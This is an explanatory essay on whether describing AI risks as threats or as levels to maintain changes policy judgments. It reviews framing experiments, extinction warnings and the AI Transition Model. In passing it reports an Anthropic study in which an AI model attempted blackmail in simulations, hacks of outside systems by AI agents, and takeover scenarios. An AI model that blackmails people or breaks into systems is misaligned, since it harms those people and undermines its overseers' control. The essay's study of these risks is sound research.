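# Describing AI risks as threats or as levels to maintain: effects on policy judgments

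## Threats and levels as two descriptions of the same risk

An AI risk is a possible harm from the development or use of artificial intelligence. People can describe the same risk as a threat, which is a harmful event or decline that somebody should prevent, or as a level, which is a measurable condition that should stay at or above some value. For example, they can warn that AI will erode public trust, or say that public trust should not drop below a certain point. In the AI Transition Model, a framework built from level descriptions, the term for such a condition is "parameter". Psychologists and political scientists have studied for decades how the presentation of a problem changes people's judgments of it, a subject they call framing. Their findings bear on whether the choice between threat and level affects how serious, urgent and worth funding the public and policymakers judge a risk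 to be.

Human oversight is people's ability to check what AI systems do and to stop or correct them. The following two texts, invented for illustration, describe its weakening.

> *As a threat:* Companies are handing decisions to AI systems faster than their staff can check them. If this goes on, people will lose the ability to catch and reverse the systems' mistakes.

> *As a level:* Human reviewers can now check and reverse 92% of the important decisions that AI systems make, and policy should keep that figure at 90% or higher.

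Most people who accept one of these descriptions would probably accept the other, but the two differ in four ways, any of which could affect a reader's policy judgment.

The most visible difference is that the threat text uses negative words ("lose", "mistakes") and the level text uses positive ones ("able", "keep"). A less visible difference is the reference point, the state against which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. Someone who reads the threat text probably starts from the oversight that exists now and pictures it declining. The level text offers two starting points, today's 92% and the floor of 90%, and a reader who picks the floor may conclude that things are slightly better than they need to be. The threat text also describes companies doing something a reader could object to, while the level text has no culprit and no event. Only the level text includes a number,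 which could alarm a reader or, because it is above the floor, reassure one.

Neither format requires any of these features. "At this rate the share of AI decisions that staff can reverse will fall from 92% to 70%" is a threat description with a number. "Oversight must never sink to a dangerous level" is a level description with negative wording and no number. So if an experiment using the two texts above finds that threat readers worry more, the result applies to those texts but gives little evidence about which of the four differences caused the extra worry.

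A level that must not fall implies a loss, just as a threat does. "Keep oversight above 90%" sounds positive, but the outcome to avoid is the same decline predicted in the threat text. Positive wording often goes with an implied gain, but here it does not. This limits what can be concluded from the many experiments on gain frames, which describe an option by the good it brings, and loss frames, which describe it by the bad it avoids. They would already answer the question only if a level were a gain frame and a threat were a loss frame.

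### Equivalent wordings and different emphases

Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, describe the field's main distinction, between equivalency framing and emphasis framing. In equivalency framing, a writer states the same fact in one of two logically equivalent ways, such as "reviewers can reverse 92% of AI decisions" or "reviewers cannot reverse 8% of AI decisions." In emphasis framing, writers stress different facts, values or arguments about the same issue. For example, one politician may present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act and another as government spending.

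People who react differently to 92% and 8% violate description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should produce the same preference. Different reactions to emphasis framing don't violate it, because the two audiences have received different reasons. The two oversight texts are mostly a case of emphasis framing, since one contains a claim about what companies are doing and a forecast, while the other contains a measurement and a standard. A pure equivalency test of threat against level would need both texts to contain the same figure, forecast and actor, and few real documents come in such pairs.

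Most of the evidence on political framing concerns emphasis framing. Sahn and colleagues report that Brugman and Burgers coded 372 political framing experiments and found that only 10% involved equivalency framing.

Equivalency framing has its own subdivisions. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that the literature looked contradictory because researchers were using one word for three different manipulations, each with its own kind of effect:

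- Attribute framing gives one property of a thing a positive or a negative label, such as ground beef that is 80% lean or 20% fat. It affects how people evaluate the thing. The 92% and 8% versions of the oversight figure belong here.
- Goal framing, also known as message framing, presents either the benefits of doing something or the costs of not doing it. It affects how persuasive a message is. An AI example would be "if we fund audits, people will keep control of these systems" against "if we do not fund audits, people will lose control of them".
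- Risky-choice framing describes a sure option and a gamble in terms of gains or in terms of losses. It affects people's willingness to take the gamble.

These types of framing apply to AI risk to different degrees. Asking people to rate the seriousness of a weakening in oversight is close to attribute framing, and asking them to support a budget for audits is closer to goal framing. Risky-choice framing is the least applicable, since surveys on AI policy rarely offer a choice between a certain result and a gamble. It also has the most famous experiment and the best-established effect, which is one reason to be careful about applying its findings to AI policy.

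Sahn and colleagues distinguish a further case, in which a policy whose results are certain is described as either increasing a good outcome or reducing a bad one. This closely resembles the contrast between "keep oversight up" and "stop oversight from eroding". They sorted 38 equivalency experiments from the Brugman and Burgers collection and found five on attribute framing but none on this case. They ran their own survey experiments on American social problems to fill that gap.

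### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes, which were described to one group in terms of lives saved and to another in terms of deaths.

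| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two sure options are the same programme. The two gambles are also identical, and every option leaves 200 survivors on average. Yet 28% of students preferred the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, compared with 78% when they were described in terms of deaths.

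The effect has replicated, though usually at a smaller size. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults four problems of this kind, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wordings, participants took the gamble in 23.8% of choices about gains and 47.5% of choices about losses. When the options described both outcomes, such as how many people would live and how many would die, the gap shrank to 25.0% against 34.9%. Much of the standard effect therefore seems to come from what each wording leaves out, and threat and level descriptions both leave a lot out.

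The most useful part of the disease problem for the AI question is that its two wordings have different reference points. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, pointed out that the "saved" wording starts from a state in which the disease has killed 600 people, so every survivor is a gain. The "die" wording starts from a state in which nobody dies of the disease, so the best possible outcome is "the maintenance of this state" and any other outcome is a loss.

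This nearly reverses the shortcut. A level description makes the goal maintaining a good state, which in the disease problem belongs to the loss version. A threat description could lead readers to treat the decline as already coming, so a policy that stops it would look like a rescue, as in the "saved" version. Whether people read AI texts this way is an empirical question, but the logic alone shows that nobody can infer the reference point from the format.

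### What a loss weighs

Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease result with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In this theory people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, and a value function converts each change into how good or bad it feels. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the function a form that researchers still use. With their median estimates filled in, it is:

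- v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain (x at or above zero)
- v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss (x below zero)

The exponent of 0.88 makes each additional unit count slightly less than the one before. The multiplier of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

Suppose a policy determines whether oversight ends up at 90% or 80%. A reader whose reference point is 90% sees failure as a ten-point loss, with a value of −2.25 × 10^0.88, or about −17.1. A reader who already takes the drop to 80% for granted sees success as a ten-point gain, with a value of 10^0.88, or about 7.6. The policy is therefore worth more than twice as much to the first reader, although the same ten points are at stake.

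These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. The 1992 estimates come from 25 graduate students who chose between money gambles and sure sums, and nobody has shown that people weigh percentage points of human oversight the way they weigh dollars. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean multiplier of 1.955, slightly lower than the 1992 estimate, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. At that mean, the ten-point loss has a weight of about −14.8.

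Loss aversion plays no part in the result of the disease problem. Leaving aside the theory's adjustments to probabilities, the value function gives 200 sure survivors a value of 106 and a one-third chance of 600 survivors a value of 93, so the sure option wins in the "saved" version. In the "die" version, 400 sure deaths come to −438 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to −418, so the gamble wins. The multiplier of 2.25 applies to both options in the "die" version, and the gamble would still win with a multiplier of 1, because the reversal comes from the curvature of the value function. The disease problem is therefore good evidence that wording can shift a reference point, but poor evidence that a threat will weigh twice as much as a promise.

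Researchers disagree about how far prospect theory extends beyond gambles. Sahn and colleagues use it to predict that people will show more concern about a problem when it is described negatively, even when no gamble is involved. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, objects that the theory needs options that differ in risk, so it cannot predict that the label "20% fat" will put people off beef. He reports that most researchers favour a simpler explanation for attribute framing effects like this one, which is that a negative label brings negative associations to mind.

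Another explanation, which Sahn and colleagues trace to Sher and McKenzie among others, is that readers reasonably treat the choice of words as information. Speakers tend to choose negative wording when things are going badly. Sports commentators, for example, talk about a strong team's wins and a weak team's losses. Similarly, an official who mentions the 8% of AI decisions that no one can reverse is hinting that 8% is a lot. If this is how threat descriptions work, their effect should depend on whether readers think the speaker knows what a normal figure would be. The hint could have a large effect in AI oversight, where few people know what is normal.

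### How survey experiments support a causal claim

If a pollster finds that people who read alarming articles about AI also want more regulation, the articles may have persuaded them, or people who already wanted regulation may have sought the articles out. A survey experiment rules out the second explanation by assigning respondents at random to different texts and then asking everyone the same questions. The groups should then be alike on average in age, politics and prior views, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the texts.

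Researchers usually report such differences in standard deviations (SDs), which put studies with different questionnaires on a common scale. The SD measures how far answers typically fall from their average. If answers on a seven-point scale have an SD of 1.5, an effect of 0.2 SDs is a shift of 0.3 points.

How close a risk feels and what people want government to do about it can change by very different amounts, so it matters which one respondents are asked about. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), University of Michigan researchers had some people co-write a story with an AI system about their own lives under different policy futures, and compared them with people who read an expert's short text on the same topic. One experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about science funding; the other, with 894, was about the cybersecurity of satellites. Co-writing made the risk feel closer by similar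 amounts in both, 0.36 and 0.38 SDs, but its effect on policy attitudes was 0.16 SDs for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. If answers follow a bell curve, 0.16 puts the average co-writer above about 56% of the comparison group, and 0.54 above about 71%.

On the same scale, the three types of equivalency framing differ widely in their effects. Kühberger puts the effect in the disease problem at about 0.60 SDs, comparable to raising a success rate from 36% to 64%. For message framing he cites effects of around 0.10. For attribute framing he knows of no overall estimate, but one analysis of 25 studies on food found an effect of 0.82 on attitudes and 0.05 on intentions. If support for AI policy responds to framing the way persuasion does in message framing, describing a risk as a threat rather than a level may barely change that support, even where it changes how worrying the risk sounds.

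Those results are about food, health and hypothetical epidemics. A further search in December 2026 found no published experiment that describes the same AI risk to some respondents as a threat and to others as a level to maintain. The nearest studies vary something else. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment, and the positive messages lowered support for regulation. But the messages gave people different facts about AI, so this was emphasis framing. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes closer to a threat description. It surveyed people before and after they read one of five packets of articles, including one labeled "Doomsday" about severe, large-scale risks to society. The other four packets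 differed in the kind of AI system they covered and in whether the language made it sound human, so no group read about the same dangers described as levels to maintain.

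## The case for describing AI risks as threats

People who favour threat descriptions argue that bad news gets more attention than good news, that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, and that governments act when they see a danger. If so, a warning about what AI could destroy should attract more concern and money than a target for maintaining a condition that looks satisfactory today. Many of them also believe AI could kill everyone, and think a milder description would be inaccurate.

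### Warnings of extinction

The best-known example is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and groups that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the statement's signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

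The sentence describes the threat only as an outcome to avoid, with no culprit, forecast or probability. Most of its force probably comes from the comparison. Governments already have agencies, budgets and treaties for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so a reader who accepts the comparison gets a rough idea of how much effort AI deserves without seeing any measurement of the risk. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, made this argument explicitly in the press release, saying that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort.

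The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that the short statement was also meant to make this easier. It could have done so even if its wording changed no reader's mind.

Some advocates want even blunter language. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building AI far more capable than humans. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners dismiss the risk of extinction if the speaker seems embarrassed to mention it, but are more likely to treat it as an obvious and serious problem if the speaker does.

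Soares also thinks that a modest proposal can undermine a grave warning. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it, one of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have survived. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He concedes that the veto does not favor either view.

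Nate Soares cites the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, as evidence that blunt warnings work. By his count, they asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and some who praised the book privately would not do so in public. The endorsements suggest that blunt talk of extinction does not put off every serious reader, but they are weak evidence that it works better than milder language, because nobody sent a milder book to a similar group.

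The *2025 Impact report* from ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs lawmakers on extinction "without mincing words", has the same limitation. After little more than a year, the group reports that it has briefed over 200 parliamentarians and has more than 110 British lawmakers in its coalition. Those are large numbers for a small cause, but it is impossible to tell from them how many lawmakers would have joined after a briefing about, say, minimum standards of human control.

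In September 2026 warnings like these reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported more than 110 million views for Coxon's post. It also noted that such odds were not new. Hinton, for instance, had already given 10% to 20%. Researchers often use these figures to express great uncertainty, but the public heard them as a safety alarm. Passengers would react similarly if an aircraft maker's head of safety gave a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. A risk described with a number can therefore still sound alarming.

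Within days, members of Congress from both parties were calling for action, although President Trump said he was not concerned (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). In December Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and urged Congress to act (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). His bill would ban the development of superintelligent AI and require companies to stop work on other advanced systems until there were new safeguards.

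This is what one would expect if governments act on dangers, but it is hard to say how much the wording of the warnings contributed. The warnings came from insiders, one of whom had given up his job, and they followed hacks of outside systems by AI agents, which would have worried lawmakers however anyone described them. Sanders had also already proposed his ban by early September. An experiment would be needed to separate the effect of the wording from these other influences.

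### What danger texts do to readers

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports the most detailed results on the effects of a long warning. Of the 815 Americans in its final sample, 97 read the packet about AI's dangers. The packet contained seven or eight pages of excerpts from a white paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Hinton's fears, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which an AI model attempted blackmail. Everyone else read neutral explanations of either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which choose what people see on services like Netflix). All participants answered five groups of questions before and after reading.

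| Questions | Change after danger packet | Change after the four neutral packets | Evidence that the danger packet changed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility for harms (rank from 1 to 3) | User +0.02, developer +0.05, AI −0.07 | −0.11 to +0.07 | Favours no change for user and developer; inconclusive for AI |
| Loss of human control (five-point scale) | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 | Inconclusive |
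| Replacement of human workers (average share, 0 to 1) | 0.00 | −0.01 to +0.02 | Favours no change |
| Effectiveness of safety testing (five-point scale) | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 | Strong |
| AI's overall effect on society (five-point scale, higher is better) | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 | Very strong |

The last column comes from Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The researchers treat a factor above 10 as strong evidence and anything between one third and 3 as inconclusive. The factor was about 37 for safety testing and 147,324 for AI's effect on society. So people who read about the dangers had a lower opinion of AI and less faith in safety tests. Their views on who is to blame for harms and whether AI will replace workers hardly changed.

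Agreement that humans might lose control of AI fell slightly after people read about its dangers, probably because the statements they were asked about changed. Before reading, participants responded to mild claims, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they responded to stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in all five groups, but least among those who had read the danger packet. Their agreement fell by 0.15 to 0.27 points less than that of people who read the neutral texts on language models, and by 0.55 to 0.61 points less than that of people who read the texts on recommendation systems. The researchers did not test this comparison, but it suggests that the packet did make people more worried about control.

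The safety-testing questions also changed between the two surveys, and the neutral groups became slightly more confident on those questions. The before-and-after drop of 0.32 points therefore probably understates the packet's effect. The gap relative to the neutral groups is between 0.45 and 0.59 points.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers wrote two versions of each article in the neutral packets, one with human-sounding language (nobody knows how the models "think") and one without it (nobody knows "the mechanisms behind them"). When they combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no difference between the versions, and the other was inconclusive. Changing the wording had almost no effect on people's views, while new content about danger changed them in one sitting.

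This result supports telling people about dangers they have not considered, which threat descriptions usually do, but it gives no reason to think that the threat format adds anything once people know about the danger. A level description that mentioned the same blackmail tests and comparison with nuclear weapons might have worked equally well, but no participant read one. The result also does not show that wording never matters, since human-sounding verbs are only one feature of wording and are unrelated to gains and losses.

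### From worry to regulation

That survey had no question about regulation or funding, but researchers did ask about regulation in an experiment in May 2024. They recruited 3,165 people from an online panel matched to the US census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group read nothing more, while a second group also read a mock news article about AI's benefits and a third read one about its risks. Both articles were just over 400 words long and covered the same topics in similar detail. On education, for example, the benefit article described teaching tailored to each student, and the risk article described the possibility that students would stop learning to write.

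The table gives the differences from the control group in points on seven-point scales.

| Question | Benefit article | Risk article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support further development of AI? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI development? | No significant change | +0.21 |
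| Should scientists understand possible problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

(The second and third rows are identical in the published text, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

The risk article changed what people expected from AI twice as much as the benefit article did, and only the risk article changed views on regulation. Both findings are encouraging for people who want to warn the public. Loss aversion could explain the two-to-one ratio, but the articles made different claims, so the risk article may simply have had better arguments. The risk article also changed views on regulation much less than it changed expectations of AI.

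The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, against 829 for the benefit article and 877 for the risk article. The researchers may have planned unequal groups. But if the 30-second rule removed many people, and if impatient people care less about regulation, part of the +0.21 could come from removing them. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the rule applied to both groups.

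Good news about AI can also change support for regulation. In the experiment on AI and the environment by Brodeur and colleagues, positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for government subsidies to help people and firms adopt AI-enabled technology. Perhaps people are more willing to relax rules when a benefit is specific. A single experiment with one pair of articles is not enough to establish that only bad news affects views on regulation.

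An earlier experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. One group read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A second read that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither. The researchers then averaged each person's answers to three questions, about developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI, on a scale from 0 to 4.

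Support averaged 2.41 among people who read the warning, 2.59 among those who read the optimistic sentence, and 2.50 among those who read neither. Only the difference between the warning and optimistic groups, 0.17 SDs, was statistically significant. Pictures made no difference by themselves but did in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the warning appeared beside menacing film AIs such as Skynet from the *Terminator* series, and highest, at 2.70, when the optimistic sentence appeared beside images of Siri and Alexa.

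Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may have been too little to change opinion much. The later experiments used longer texts and found larger effects, which fits that explanation. But they also asked different questions and took place after chatbots had made AI familiar, so length may not fully explain the difference. The 2020 result does show that mentioning the end of humanity is not enough by itself to produce a large change in opinion.

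### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a more dramatic result from an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that AI could cause human extinction. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who put counterarguments to him, and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, attendees estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

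Of the 89 attendees who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by 20 points, which is more than the typical attendee moved. Attendees chose from seven ranges, which the researchers represent by their midpoints, so the median could only stay the same or jump, and it went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

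The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who answered both surveys agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The results therefore can't be used to predict how the general public would respond. The bias could go in either direction, because people who are already worried have less room to become more worried, but people who choose to attend such a talk may be unusually open to its argument. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the talk put some of them off, the results from the 89 would overstate its effect.

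The event also had no control group, so it cannot show that the threat description caused the increase. Some attendees may have raised their answers because they sensed what the organisers hoped to see, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Others may have reconsidered because they spent an hour thinking about the question. Even if the talk caused the increase, the effect may have come from its chain of arguments, the objections or Soares's replies rather than from the threat description. To isolate the description's effect, the organisers would have needed to present the same arguments to a second, randomly chosen audience as a case for keeping human control above some standard.

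The difference between newcomers and experts may be the most informative result. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The groups are tiny, but one would expect this pattern if people were responding to information new to them. It also fits the danger packet results, where content mattered but a change of wording did not.

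### Whether talk of death makes people turn away

A common objection is that warnings of extinction are self-defeating because people do not want to think about death. The psychological version of this objection comes from terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people find it hard to bear knowing that they will die. When reminded of death, they first push the thought away, for instance by deciding that the danger is remote. Later, once they stop consciously thinking about it, they hold more tightly to their culture's values and to whatever supports their self-esteem. A warning about AI could therefore lead some people to change the subject and others to defend existing commitments, such as a belief in technological progress or a dislike of government regulation.

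In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about something else, such as watching television. Everyone then rates people who have praised or criticised their country. In many early studies, participants who had written about death rated the critics more harshly. More recently, Many Labs 4, a project in which many laboratories repeated a 1994 study of this kind, failed to reproduce the effect, even in laboratories advised by the original researchers. Supporters of the theory have disputed the project's data analysis, so the question remains unsettled, but the effect is too uncertain to be a good basis for advice on AI.

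Even a reliable effect would not settle the objection, because rating a critic of one's country more harshly is very different from ignoring a warning about AI, and reading about human extinction is a different task from writing about one's own death.

The AI experiments are more relevant, and none of them found that reading about AI's dangers made people more relaxed about it. However, participants could not easily ignore the texts. The New York and Boston University researchers paid participants $16.50 and excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, and the 2024 experiment excluded people who skimmed. The experiments therefore show how a warning affects people who read it, but not how many people would scroll past it on their phones. The number of views on Coxon's post suggests that many would stop to look, but that number includes people who looked and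 moved on.

Describing AI risks as threats can also make them sound impossible to prevent. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, recommends in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) moving away from stories about "inevitable harms" and towards explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. A threat need not be described as inevitable, and a warning can include a remedy. But the danger packet lowered people's confidence that testing can make AI safe, which makes it awkward to use the same warning to raise money for safety tests.

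## The case for describing AI risks as levels to maintain

An official who reads that AI will erode public trust learns what to worry about, but not how much trust there is now, how fast it is falling or whether last year's law helped. People who favour describing risks as levels think a government needs this information before it can manage a risk. They want someone to name the condition at stake, measure it and set the lowest acceptable level.

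### The AI Transition Model

The clearest proposal of this kind for AI is the *AI Transition Model*, a causal map on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work about AI's long-term effects. The map starts with broad factors such as AI capabilities and human control, runs through scenarios such as a gradual AI takeover, and ends with outcomes for humanity. Its parameters are the variables that people could in principle measure. Examples in the wiki's *AI Transition Model Style Guide* include how intensely AI developers are racing and the size of the gap between safety and capability.

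The model contrasts "risk framing" ("Trust erosion is a risk we must prevent") with "parameter framing" ("Trust is a parameter that AI affects in both directions"). Unlike the first example, the second allows for AI that raises trust, but it sets no minimum level and doesn't call for maintaining one. Maintenance comes up only in relation to spending, where the question is which resources would "maintain critical parameters". So the model combines a neutral description of conditions with the goal of maintaining some of them, and a reader could accept the description without the goal.

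The model has four claimed benefits:

- Better modelling: a parameter has a current value and a trend, so analysts can estimate how much a policy would change it.
- Clearer priorities: analysts can ask which parameters matter most for a good outcome.
- Allocation of resources: governments and funders can direct money to the critical parameters.
- Tracking of progress: repeated measurement shows whether a policy is improving the parameter it was meant to improve.

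The first and last are advantages over a bare warning. If audits are supposed to help people reverse AI decisions, it is useful to know what share they could reverse before and after the audits. The second is less distinctive, because people can also rank threats by importance.

The third depends on the rule for dividing the money. Policymakers who follow the model would set priorities by "which parameters are most degraded", but money can't always improve the most degraded condition. Suppose trust has fallen by 30 points and nobody knows how to restore it, while oversight has fallen by five points and audits would recover four. Ranking by degradation would send the money to trust, where it may achieve nothing. Under the model, policymakers would also estimate what each policy would change, and ranking by those estimates would be a better rule.

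These are all benefits for people who analyse risks. The model includes no claim that readers will find a risk more serious when it appears as a parameter, or that legislators will vote more money for it. An advocate could add that budget officials like measurable targets, but that separate argument would need its own evidence.

The wiki is a project of Ozzie Gooen and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that developed forecasting tools. Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen* describes it as his main project. He has since announced, in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, that he is leaving for Google DeepMind and that QURI will have no full-time employees. He lists the software that QURI will keep running and the software it will close, but the wiki is on neither list. Language models wrote the wiki's pages, and a percentage without a citation may be a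 guess by Anthropic's model Claude. The wiki is therefore a good source on the proposal itself, but a poor one on how much trust or oversight the world has.

### From a condition to a number

The Longterm Wiki's page on human agency (roughly, people's ability to make real choices of their own) shows what it takes to turn a vague worry into a level to maintain. It gives benchmarks for several areas of life, including the two below.

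| Area | Red | Yellow | Green | Status in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information (share of content that is self-directed) | Under 10% | 30–50% | Over 70% | Yellow (35–45%) |
| Employment (who makes the decisions) | AI, and nobody reviews them | AI, with some oversight by people | People, with help from AI | Yellow to red (20–40%) |

The first step is to define healthy agency. On the wiki, it means informed choices, preferences that no influence system has manufactured, real alternatives, ways to contest decisions, and the option of leaving AI-run systems. This definition is a reasonable value judgment.

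The second step is to choose something to count. Researchers could measure the share of content that people choose for themselves, for example by logging whether someone searched for a video or a recommendation system supplied it. They would first have to decide whether picking the third of ten recommended videos counts as self-directed, and their decision could change the result greatly. The share also covers only part of the definition, because someone who searches for everything they read may still have no way to contest an automated decision about their job.

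The last two steps are the current value and the limits, and the table seems to rest on guesswork for both. It has no column for the method behind the 35–45% figure. The limits are round numbers with gaps between them, so a society with 20% or 60% self-directed content would have no colour. The employment row gives its limits in words but its status as a percentage, and it is unclear whether 20–40% refers to decisions, employers or something else.

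Yet a busy legislator would probably remember the colour. "Yellow" suggests a problem that deserves attention but is not an emergency. If the wiki had drawn the top of the red band at 50%, the same estimate would have been red. With a level description, how serious a risk seems can depend on where somebody set the boundaries between bands.

### Planetary boundaries

Environmental policy has a much more established system of levels with limits. In 2009 the Earth scientist Johan Rockström and about two dozen colleagues proposed "planetary boundaries" for nine processes that help keep the planet stable, such as climate, freshwater and the ozone layer. Together the boundaries mark out what the group calls a "safe operating space for humanity".

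Scientists track each process with one or two control variables, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025*. *On the system properties of the planetary boundaries* (2013) explains that Rockström's group decided where safety ends by looking at how much conditions had varied during the Holocene, roughly the past 12,000 years, in which farming and cities developed. For carbon dioxide in the air, the boundary is 350 parts per million and the high-risk zone begins at 450. The 2025 figure was 423, between the two, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*.

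A system like this reassures people while levels stay within their limits, but it can sound as alarming as a threat description once they cross them. The website of PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) states that "we have breached 7 out of 9 Planetary Boundaries" and that we have to act now. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports that all seven are at their worst recorded levels. Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) reports that four of them, including climate change, are in the high-risk zone.

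Critics have therefore concentrated on where the limits are set. *Discover* quotes a *Nature* editorial, published alongside the 2009 proposal, that welcomed the attempt but called most of the exact values arbitrary. A later critique, *Planetary Boundaries*, explains that most of the nine processes have no global tipping point, a value beyond which the system starts to behave in a fundamentally different way. Without a tipping point, a looser limit simply allows more damage, and no natural threshold determines where the limit should be.

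Supporters of the framework accept much of this. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the planetary boundaries framework* (2017) replies that the framework assumes no tipping point for most processes, and does not place a boundary at the tipping point even where one probably exists. This answers the charge that supporters had misunderstood the science, but it also means that each limit reflects a choice about how much risk to accept, which scientists have no special authority to make for everyone. Robinson and Maggs object that such limits can present researchers' value judgments as scientific fact, and Teran Mantovani, Williams and colleagues want democratic processes to help define the limits.

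The freshwater limit has attracted harsher criticism. *A planetary boundary on freshwater use is misleading* argues that nobody has shown how water use in separate river basins adds up to a danger for the whole planet. It therefore calls a global limit "arbitrary, premature, and misleading", and a dangerous basis for policy.

A limit can also obscure the drawbacks of meeting it. Scientific American's *Walking the Line* cites a review in which Linus Blomqvist and colleagues make this point about nitrogen. Food grown with synthetic fertiliser feeds more than half the world's people, so sharply cutting fertiliser use to get back under the nitrogen limit could hurt them badly. Requiring a minimum level of human oversight of AI would have drawbacks too, because staff who review a hospital's AI decisions have less time for patients.

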